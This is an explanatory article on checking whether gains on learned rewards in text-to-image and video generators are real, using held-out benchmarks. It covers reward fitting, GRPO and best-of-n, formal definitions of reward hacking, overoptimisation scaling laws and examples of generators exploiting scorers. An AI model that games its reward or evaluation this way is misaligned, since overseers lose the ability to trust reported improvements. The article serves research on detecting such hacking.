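# Dual-metric tests of whether a gain on a learned reward is real in generative models

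## Learned rewards, benchmarks and the two explanations of a higher score

A text-to-image or text-to-video generator turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture or a clip. Developers first train it on large collections of captioned images or videos. Many then add a second stage, which trains the generator to get higher ratings from an automatic scorer. The scorer is often a neural network trained on records of which of two images people preferred. The rating from such a network is a *learned reward*. The *optimised reward* is whatever score training or selection is meant to raise.

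This second stage normally raises the optimised reward, as intended. The outputs may have become better in ways that people care about, or the generator may have drifted towards outputs that the scorer overrates. Evaluators cannot tell which from the optimised reward alone, so they take a second measurement on a *held-out benchmark*, a set of prompts with its own scoring method that nobody used as a training signal. Often they choose a *holistic benchmark*, which covers many aspects of quality and usually reports an average. The *dual-metric test* counts a gain as real only if the held-out benchmark score also rises, or at least does not fall.

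### From human choices to a score

People find it easier to say which of two images they prefer than to score each one, so the training data for learned rewards consist mostly of pairs. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected its pairs through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image, and the user chose again. The training set held 583,747 judgments from 4,375 users, and the reward fitted to it is PickScore.

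The fitting rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The network gives each image a score r, which depends on the image and the prompt. The model then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose image A scores 2.0 and image B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If the person chose A, the penalty for this pair is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over all pairs, so the choices it predicted worst change it the most. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training objectives of three widely used image rewards, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, all reduce to this formula when there are no ties. The paper's own reward, also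 called HPSv3, replaces each score with a bell curve to allow for doubtful labels. This change added 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on the paper's test set, while switching to a larger, newer underlying network added 13.4.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, so a reward has no natural zero and no unit of quality.

The training data also constrain a learned reward's scores only for the kinds of image and prompt they contain. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that about 15% of the prompts in one popular collection named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski, and they had ChatGPT remove such style words before training HPSv2. Their reward predicts 83.3% of human choices on its own test set. On the newer images of the HPSv3 test set, Ma and colleagues measured 65.3% for HPSv2 and 58.6%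 for ImageReward, where guessing would give 50%. HPSv3 reached 76.9%, but it was trained on data of the same kind.

Some of the remaining error comes from the human raters. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and two annotators agreed on only about 65% of pairs. PickScore matched users' choices more often than human experts did (70.5% against 68.0%), but the experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

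### Pushing a generator towards high reward

Most current generators start from random noise and turn it into an image over a series of steps. *Reinforcement learning* treats each step as an action and pays out the reward on the finished image. A common version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, set out for image generators. For each prompt the generator draws a group of images and the scorer rates them. Training then computes an *advantage* for each image: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Steps that led to above-average images become more probable, and the others less so. To keep the generator from wandering too far, the objective subtracts a penalty:

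average advantage − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the starting model, and the constant β sets how strongly the training objective penalizes that movement.

Dividing by the standard deviation lets tiny differences in score, which may be pure noise, affect training as much as large ones. Four images with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. Wang, Li and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the damage that prolonged training does. They replace the scores with win rates, obtained by having a model compare the images two at a time. In this evenly spaced example, the win rates (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1) would give the same four advantages, so the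 change would help only if the pairwise comparisons put the images in a better order.

*Reward gradients* raise the score more directly. Because the scorer is a differentiable network, one can calculate which small change to the generator would raise the score, and make that change. Xu and colleagues do this with a method named ReFL. They noticed that in a 40-step generation, rewards computed before step 15 indicate little about the final image, while those computed after step 30 reliably separate good images from bad. ReFL therefore runs the generator to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and sends the gradient back through that one step. It also trains on the original objective, because without it the generator quickly overfits to the scorer. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and applies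 the gradient to the starting noise, for up to 50 rounds per image. It also guards against exploiting the scorer, by combining several rewards and adding a term that keeps the noise looking like ordinary noise.

The third method, *best-of-n*, needs no gradient or training. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Kirstain and colleagues drew 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning", and kept the image with the highest PickScore. Human judges preferred it to a plain single sample 71.4% of the time, so in this case a higher score did come with better images. But best-of-n still optimises the reward, so the top-scoring image tends to be both good and scored too highly. The more images one draws, the more such scoring errors can affect which one is kept.

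It is not settled whether some of these routes are more prone to exploitation than others. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods are more vulnerable because they have direct access to the scorer's gradients. They also found plenty of exploitation in their own experiments with reinforcement learning.

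### Three senses of "alignment"

The word "alignment" has different meanings in this literature. In the narrowest sense, an image is aligned if it matches its prompt, for example by showing three red apples when the prompt asked for them. In a second sense, a generator is aligned if people like what it produces. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended.

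Papers on image and video generation mostly use "alignment" to mean prompt match or human preference. Work on video sometimes uses the term more broadly. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also includes physical plausibility, consistency over time and the avoidance of unsafe content. The safety sense of the term matters here mainly because the theory of reward hacking developed around it.

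Prompt match and human preference overlap but are not the same. HPSv3's annotators were instructed not to judge by the match between text and image alone. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favored the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. When Hong and colleagues trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on a human-preference reward, its aesthetic scores rose and its prompt-match scores fell. Training on an object detector's output had roughly the opposite effect. The experiment used only automatic scores, so it shows that they can conflict but not which of them better matches human judgment.

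### The scorers and the benchmarks

Learned preference rewards estimate how much people would like an output. Rule-based rewards check a specific property of it. For example, an object detector looks for the objects named in the prompt and a program counts them, or a text reader transcribes the lettering in the image and a program compares it with the requested words. The detector and the text reader are neural networks too, but a programmer writes the rule that turns their findings into a score, and that rule does not model human taste. A growing group of scorers falls between these two types and works by asking a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, questions about the image. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) adapts such a model into *UnifiedReward*, which rates both images and videos, singly or in pairs.

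The table lists the instruments used repeatedly in studies of the dual-metric test. CLIP and BLIP are older networks that relate images to text, and Qwen2-VL is a newer multimodal language model.

| Instrument | What it scores | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned rewards** | | |
| PickScore | Human preference between images for a prompt | CLIP ViT-H/14, fitted to 583,747 choices by app users |
| HPSv2 | The same | CLIP ViT-H/14, fitted to 645,090 choices by paid annotators |
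| HPSv3 | The same, with real photographs among the images | Qwen2-VL-7B, fitted to about 1.5 million pairs |
| ImageReward | The same | BLIP, with 136,892 annotated pairs |
| UnifiedReward | Quality of images and videos | A multimodal language model, fitted to preference data |
| VideoAlign | Visual quality, motion quality and prompt match of videos | Qwen2-VL, fitted to human judgments of videos |
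| **Benchmarks** | | |
| GenEval | Presence, number, colour and position of requested objects | An object detector and fixed rules, with CLIP for colour |
| DrawBench | 200 prompts in 11 categories | No automatic scorer of its own; evaluators supply people or a learned reward |
| UniGenBench | 600 prompts over 10 dimensions and 27 sub-dimensions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, checking one to five listed points per prompt |
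| DPG-Bench | Match to long, detailed prompts | A model that answers questions about the image |
| VBench | 16 aspects of video, among them flicker and smoothness of motion | A separate automatic measure for each aspect |

Whether a metric counts as a reward or a benchmark depends mostly on how it is used. Developers have trained generators on GenEval's rules, and evaluators regularly report PickScore as a benchmark. PickScore and HPSv2 also start from the same CLIP network, so each is a weaker check on the other.

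Learned and rule-based scorers tend to fail in different ways. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that had a visible defect, such as a distorted object. The preference reward HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94, little better than chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it found the requested objects and its rule did not cover distortion. The set is small, and Hong and colleagues built it to motivate their own new reward. The contrast is still plausible in general, because a learned reward can be biased about almost anything, whereas a rule's errors come mostly from what it does not check.

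### Improvement, inflation and reward hacking

When a developer trains a generator on a reward and the reward goes up, part of the rise may be real improvement and part may be inflation. *True quality* is what people actually want from the outputs, and no automatic score measures it exactly. *Inflation* is the part of the rise in reward that isn't matched by a rise in true quality. Suppose the reward predicts that people will prefer the new images to the old ones 80% of the time, but they actually do so 60% of the time. The generator has improved, but by less than the reward predicted.

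*Reward hacking* is the bad end of this range, and in image generators it often has a recognisable look. Ma and colleagues trained an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on several rewards, and the version trained on HPSv2 filled its pictures with pointless accessories and decorative light effects. Wang, Li and colleagues report oversaturated colours under HPSv2 and an unnaturally dark style under UnifiedReward. Both groups were promoting their own method and relied here on example images, so their reports are better evidence of what hacking looks like than of how common it is.

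The formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is whatever decides how a system acts; here it is the generator. For Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a pair of rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards put in opposite orders:

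J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J is the average reward a policy earns. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, so raising one can never lower the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

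The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not, but a generator produces outputs with certain probabilities, which training can shift by any small amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such probabilistic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The result still holds for the subset of policies that already do well on the proxy.

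A scorer can fail this standard even if it ranks every single image correctly. Imagine one prompt and three possible images, with these values:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The reward ranks the three outputs correctly but overrates B. A generator that produces C 70% of the time and A 30% of the time averages 0.7 on both measures. If training makes it always produce B, the reward rises to 0.8 while true quality falls to 0.5. To rule this out, the reward would have to match true quality in the spacing of its scores as well as their order, which a network fitted to a few hundred thousand noisy choices will not do.

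The theorem is easy to overinterpret, because a reward counts as hackable if some harmful change would raise it, even if training would never find that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict, since ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order is enough, however unlikely training is to reach them. The result also doesn't hold for finite sets of policies, for which they prove that some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. An evaluator choosing among five saved versions of a generator has such a finite set, and an imperfect reward may rank those five correctly, though nothing guarantees that the evaluator's particular reward will.

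Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the strict standard too demanding for practice, so *Correlated Proxies* defines hacking relative to a starting point. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a *base policy*. For an image generator, the natural base policy is the model before the extra training. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The correlation may be real at the start and break down as training moves the generator towards outputs that the base policy rarely produced. In work on image generation, Hong and colleagues also use the term when the reward rises and quality fails to improve. Both definitions call for comparing the trained generator with the one it started from, on a measure of quality that was not used in training.

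## How reward and true quality separate as optimisation continues

Comparing a trained generator with its starting point gives a single difference, whose size depends on when training stopped. True quality may rise for a while and then fall as the reward keeps rising. Tracking this change requires measuring true quality many times during training, which is expensive if people are paid to do it. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from experiments on language models in which a second network, rather than people, rates quality.

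### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that later work builds on. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the *gold reward*, meaning that they treated its scores as the truth. For each of 100,000 pairs of a language model's answers to written instructions, they labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of these synthetic comparisons for checking and trained smaller *proxy* rewards, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised the language model against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

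The average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The two diverged because the proxies had learned the gold reward imperfectly. The synthetic labels contained no human inconsistency, so that cannot explain the gap.

One of the paper's examples shows both the effect and a weakness of the method. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold reward makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want.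 Results for single prompts are also erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

### Two fitted curves

To compare results across proxies, Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-n they calculated it directly:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 16 outputs has a KL of about 1.8, and the best of 1,000 about 5.9. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gain R in gold reward:

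best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve then bends down. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward began to fall later in optimisation.

Both formulas are empirical fits, but the evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right close to the start, because it implies an infinitely steep climb at d = 0.

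Two other results from the experiment bear on when to stop optimising. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that the second result may depend heavily on their training settings.

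### What a before-and-after comparison misses

In the best-of-n formula, the gain in true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope α − 2βd is zero, and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. Because KL is the square of d, a model past its peak still beats its starting point until it reaches four times the peak's KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain with respect to d is α − β ln d − β, so the gain peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero where ln d = α/β. At that point, d is e times its value at the peak, and KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

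Suppose that α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 in a reinforcement-learning run. These are made-up values, chosen to give a typical shape:

| KL from the starting model | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 20 (peak) | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 148 (break-even) | 0.00 |
| 200 | −0.42 |

An evaluator who tests only the starting model and the model at KL 100 finds a gain of 0.39 and passes the run. The pass is correct because the model did improve, but by KL 100 it has lost more than half of its peak gain. Two endpoint measurements cannot reveal this loss, however accurate they are, but running the benchmark on a few checkpoints from the middle of training would.

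Training can also continue far past the point of peak quality. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the fitted formula, a run twice the ideal length keeps about 61% of the peak gain, and quality returns to its starting level only at about 2.7 times the ideal length.

Over-optimisation is less of a risk with best-of-n, because KL grows slowly with n. If gold reward peaks at a KL of 4, the best n is about 150, and gold reward doesn't fall back to the level of a single random sample until n is about 24 million. At n = 1,000 the model would still have 95% of its peak gain. With a poor proxy, gold reward could peak much earlier, but if the formula holds, best-of-n in ordinary use is unlikely to make outputs worse than a single random sample.

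### Whether image generators follow the same curve

There is some evidence of the same pattern in image generation. *ROCM* (2025) trains consistency models, a type of fast image generator, on learned rewards with a KL penalty. As the researchers weakened the penalty, actual preference improved to a peak and then declined. The oversaturation that Wang and colleagues saw under HPSv2 was more abrupt, with image quality collapsing at around step 160 while the reward kept rising.

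Neither study fitted the formulas from the gold-reward experiment, so the factors of 4 and 7.4 are best read as a warning about endpoints rather than as numbers to apply to an image generator. Quality also doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws on an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which quality can also improve steadily, decline from the outset, or decline and then improve. In the last case, an early check would reject a run that would have turned out well. The paper also notes that a reward that overrates every output by the same amount does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the outputs that optimisation moves towards.

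### Noise shrinks a gain

The simplest kind of error is random noise. Suppose that the reward of each output is its true quality X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with quality, and that both follow bell curves. If one selects an output because of its high reward, some of that reward will be luck. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an output with reward r:

expected quality = mean of X + (r − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

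The real share of a gain in reward is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half, so an image that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of that of quality, the share is 80%. A second score would show the real gain if its errors were independent of the first score's, but would overstate it if the two sets of errors were positively correlated.

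In this model, expected quality always rises with reward, though by less than the reward does. The observed decline in quality under further optimisation must therefore have another cause, or the noise must have a different distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimisation on quality depends on how the reward's error is distributed. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. With a heavy-tailed error, extreme values are common enough that the highest rewards come almost entirely from extreme errors. As the reward threshold for selecting outputs rises, average quality then returns to its starting level, even if it rose at first.

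The paper tested two reward models for language and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. It also says that the errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice. If they were independent, a better output would always have at least as good a chance of selection as a worse one. Selection could then waste effort on noise, but it couldn't push average quality below the starting level. Quality can fall below that level only if the reward's errors favour poor outputs.

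### Rare outputs that the reward overrates

Gao and colleagues think most of the decline in their experiment came from the proxy's failures on unfamiliar outputs. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a proxy could learn that rule and apply it to answers far longer than any it was trained on, where extra length no longer helps. They call this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They link it to β, the constant that bends the curve down, and use the shrinkage from noise to explain the early part of the curve, where gold reward climbs more slowly than proxy reward.

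*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how reward and true quality can separate. A generator has three possible outputs for a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If the qualities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the third output has the spurious feature, with a value of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.64.

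On the starting generator's outputs, this reward looks excellent. Its correlation with quality is 0.89, because the two common outputs are in the right order and the third hardly ever appears. Best-of-n changes that:

| Outputs drawn (n) | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 26 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With five draws, selection mostly replaces the second output with the first, which improves true quality. With a hundred, the rare third output appears in most batches and is selected whenever it does. The reward rises throughout, while quality peaks at n = 5 and is below its starting level from n = 27. The reward function itself does not change between the second row and the last. A check on the starting generator's own outputs would have contained too few examples of the third output to reveal the problem.

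### How much optimisation the preference data support

If unfamiliar outputs are the problem, more preference data should allow more optimisation before quality stops improving. Gao and colleagues did find that more data gave better gold scores, but no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

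√min(ln M, K)

Optimisation can be treated as selecting from a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, at most 2M, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt. At best, one can pick the top response among these 2pM or so. The expected maximum of m draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average, so the data cap the gain at about σ√(2 ln(2pM)). Separately, a model that stays within a KL of K can gain at most σ√(2K), regardless of the data. The smaller cap applies, so for small KL budgets the gain grows in proportion to √K, which is the early climb that Gao and colleagues observed.

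To test the part about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded, for each proxy, the highest average gold gain that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

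These results firmly rule out gains proportional to the amount of data. They are less decisive about the square root, because plain ln M explained 99.0% for the same proxy and did slightly better than the square root when the researchers added noise to the proxy's labels. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. What M measures is also somewhat ambiguous, because the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts.

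The KL budget should grow in step with ln(pM), because a smaller budget misses available gains and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Increasing that number from a thousand to a million raises the cap by only about 41%.

Applying this to an image reward takes some guesswork. PickScore's 583,747 judgments would support a KL of about 13 if all of them were relevant to every prompt, but only about 6 if one in a thousand were. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised quantity, and their theory fixes the budget only up to a constant. Their experiments used no human preferences and approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting stored responses. The formula is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget when the dataset grows than for setting one from scratch.

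### Accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide

Developers usually compare learned rewards by their accuracy on a fixed set of human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why the more accurate reward is not necessarily the safer one to optimise. Accuracy is measured on one distribution of outputs, but training moves the generator to another, where the reward may no longer predict human choices well.

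Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a striking case. They compared two language models that act as rewards by writing out their reasons and then naming the better of two answers. On three standard tests the two were almost level:

| Test | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

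The researchers then trained the same language model, Qwen3-8B, twice under the same conditions, once with Qwen3-14B providing the reward and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general tasks, but the average score of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same benchmarks.

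Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the reasons behind a reward model's choices. A model can choose the right answer because it has a bulleted list, when the answer is actually better because it is kinder to the user. An accuracy test counts this choice as correct, but training on it produces bulleted lists. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated only weakly with the results of training (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test). A stricter score that also requires sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

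The collapse is good evidence that equal accuracy doesn't mean equal robustness. The correlations call for more caution because they come from only a handful of reward models, most of them closely related, and accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied only between about 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to predict much. Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model, both wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the other reasons matched them.

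Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence to the contrary, in that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons seemed about equally robust to best-of-n optimisation. But these proxies shared an architecture and learned from the same gold reward, so they probably made similar mistakes. Test accuracy may predict robustness fairly well among such similar models but poorly across reward models built in different ways. Most image rewards are built differently from one another. PickScore and HPSv3, for instance, differ in both their underlying networks and their data. PickScore and similar image rewards also output no reasons to check, so the stricter score can't be computed for them.

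### Selection and training compared on images

In the gold-reward experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

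Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared the methods on images, using judges that neither method had optimised. The starting generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For reinforcement learning, Bhatnagar took a public version of it trained on GenEval's object detector, so the optimised reward here was a rule-based one. For best-of-n, several different scorers picked the best of 16 images from the starting generator. An image counted as correct if both a multimodal language model and a second object detector found that it matched the prompt. The test used 398 new prompts:

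| Image | Correct |
|---|---|
| One from the starting generator | 41.2% |
| Best of 16, picked by PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16, picked by a multimodal model | 58.8% |
| Best of 16, with a perfect picker | 75.6% |
| One from the trained generator | 68.0% |

Training on the detector clearly produced a real gain in prompt match, since the gain also appears on new prompts and with new judges. Best-of-n did less well, mainly because of the pickers. The 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of prompts, but selecting with PickScore achieved only about 5 of the possible 34 percentage points of improvement. PickScore estimates preference, so it may have chosen more attractive images, but the result shows that a high learned reward can be a poor guide to a particular aspect of quality.

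Accuracy hardly declined under best-of-n. With the multimodal model as the selector, accuracy was still rising at 32 images, and on the hardest prompts it rose until about 120 images and then levelled off. The one exception was a group of prompts about objects that GenEval's detector does not cover, where accuracy peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32. This fits the slow overshoot that the best-of-n formula implies.

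A learned reward can go wrong sooner when it is used to select among candidates. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), selecting by ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, where it stayed. When images were selected by HPSv3 instead, the ImageReward score levelled off at about 0.65. The images selected by ImageReward tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt.

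Bhatnagar also had people check the comparison between one image from the trained generator and the best of 16 picked by the multimodal model. Two rounds of these human checks put the trained generator ahead by 5.5 and 6.5 points. On the first round's images, the detector judge put it 10.8 points ahead and the multimodal judge put it 0.5 points behind. Each judge favoured the method that relied on a scorer of its own kind. The detector judge marked 90% of the trained generator's correct images as correct, but only 79% of the correct best-of-16 images. The multimodal judge wrongly marked 35% of the incorrect best-of-16 images as correct, compared with 19% of the trained generator's incorrect images.

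The benefit of training also depended heavily on the type of prompt, which the averages don't show. On prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, people judged the trained generator ahead by 37 and 39 points in the two rounds. On all other prompts, the two methods were about equal. A benchmark with more position prompts would therefore have shown a much larger benefit from training.

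The trained generator in the main comparison used a small KL penalty. Bhatnagar also tried a version trained without the penalty, which was less accurate on the new prompts and did no better than best-of-16. This was only one run, but it suggests that a KL penalty, or stopping early, can preserve gains that longer optimisation would lose, even when the reward is a fixed rule.

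## The dual-metric test step by step, with image and video cases

Most developers check a trained generator less thoroughly than Bhatnagar did. They report the optimised reward and one or more benchmarks before and after training, and call the gain real if the benchmark scores did not fall. The verdict depends on which baseline and benchmarks they choose, and on how large a loss they count as a fall.

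### The procedure

The evaluator first specifies the optimised reward by naming the scorer, its version and, if it combines several scores, their weights. Changing the weights in effect changes the reward. A generator that gains on one of VideoAlign's three scores and loses on another, for example, can still raise the total, depending on the weights.

Next, before training, the evaluator should choose a held-out benchmark, a way to summarise its scores and a rule for interpreting them. If training changed nothing the benchmarks measure, and noise alone moved each score up or down with equal probability, the score on a single benchmark chosen in advance would rise half the time. An evaluator who could choose among five independent benchmarks afterwards would find at least one higher score with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

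The evaluator then scores the starting model and the trained model on both measures, using the same prompts, sampling settings and judge for each, and preferably prompts that training did not use. Small differences in set-up can change the scores a lot. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the makers of HPSv3) lists UniGenBench scores of 51.84 and 61.30 for the image generator FLUX.1 Dev before any extra training. The lower score comes from tests that used an open model, Qwen-72B, as the judge and switched off guidance, a sampling setting that ties images more closely to the prompt. The higher score comes from a comparison with other developers' generators that used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. One trained version of FLUX scored 58.50 under the same conditions as the lower score, a gain of nearly 7 points. Using 61.30 as the baseline would turn that gain into a loss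 of nearly 3.

What remains is to subtract. Writing R for the optimised reward and B for the benchmark:

ΔR = R(trained model) − R(starting model)

ΔB = B(trained model) − B(starting model)

The pair of changes falls into one of four cells:

| Reward | Benchmark | What the evaluator may infer | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Something that both scores value has increased, so a real gain is more likely | Both scores make the same mistake, or the benchmark rose by chance |
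| Rises | Falls | Training cost something that the benchmark measures, perhaps through reward hacking | The developer accepted the loss as a trade-off, the baseline is wrong, or the fall is noise |
| Rises | Stays flat | The gain did not carry over to the benchmark | The benchmark does not measure what improved, or gains and losses on different aspects cancel out |
| Does not rise | Does not rise | Training failed, so there is no gain to test | The run was too short, or the KL penalty was too strong |

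Occasionally the benchmark score rises although the reward does not. The generator may have improved by accident, but there is again no reward gain to test.

### Strict and tolerant rules

The *strict rule* accepts a gain only if the benchmark rises as well:

ΔR > 0 and ΔB > 0

The *tolerant rule* accepts it if the benchmark does not fall by more than a stated margin m:

ΔR > 0 and ΔB ≥ −m

The strict rule makes most sense for a broad reward. HPSv3, for example, is supposed to predict what people like in general, so if a generator scores much higher on it, a broad benchmark should rise too, and a flat one is a reason for doubt. Training on a narrow reward, such as drawing the right number of giraffes, gives no reason to expect prettier pictures, so a strict rule applied to an image-quality score would reject many successful runs. In that case the developer claims that one ability improved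 without much damage elsewhere, and the tolerant rule tests that claim.

Choosing the margin m is the hard part. It can't be a percentage, because learned rewards have no natural zero. Even for a single scorer, a margin doesn't carry over from one paper to another. PickScore values are around 22 in some papers and around 0.74 in others, evidently because the researchers scaled them differently. The margin should be larger than the change from scoring the same model twice, and smaller than the loss in a run that has clearly gone wrong. Few papers report either figure, but one well-known experiment includes runs that went wrong.

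### The same reward with and without a KL penalty

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO to the kind of generator that now dominates image generation and tried it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one pair of runs, the optimised reward came from GenEval's object detector and rules, with partial credit for near misses. For counting, the reward was 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. In another pair, the generator had to draw a sign with given words on it. The reward was 1 minus the ratio of wrong characters, as judged by a text reader, to the length of the text, with a floor of zero. Both rewards are rule-based, so these runs illustrate the dual-metric test in general rather than errors in a model of human taste.

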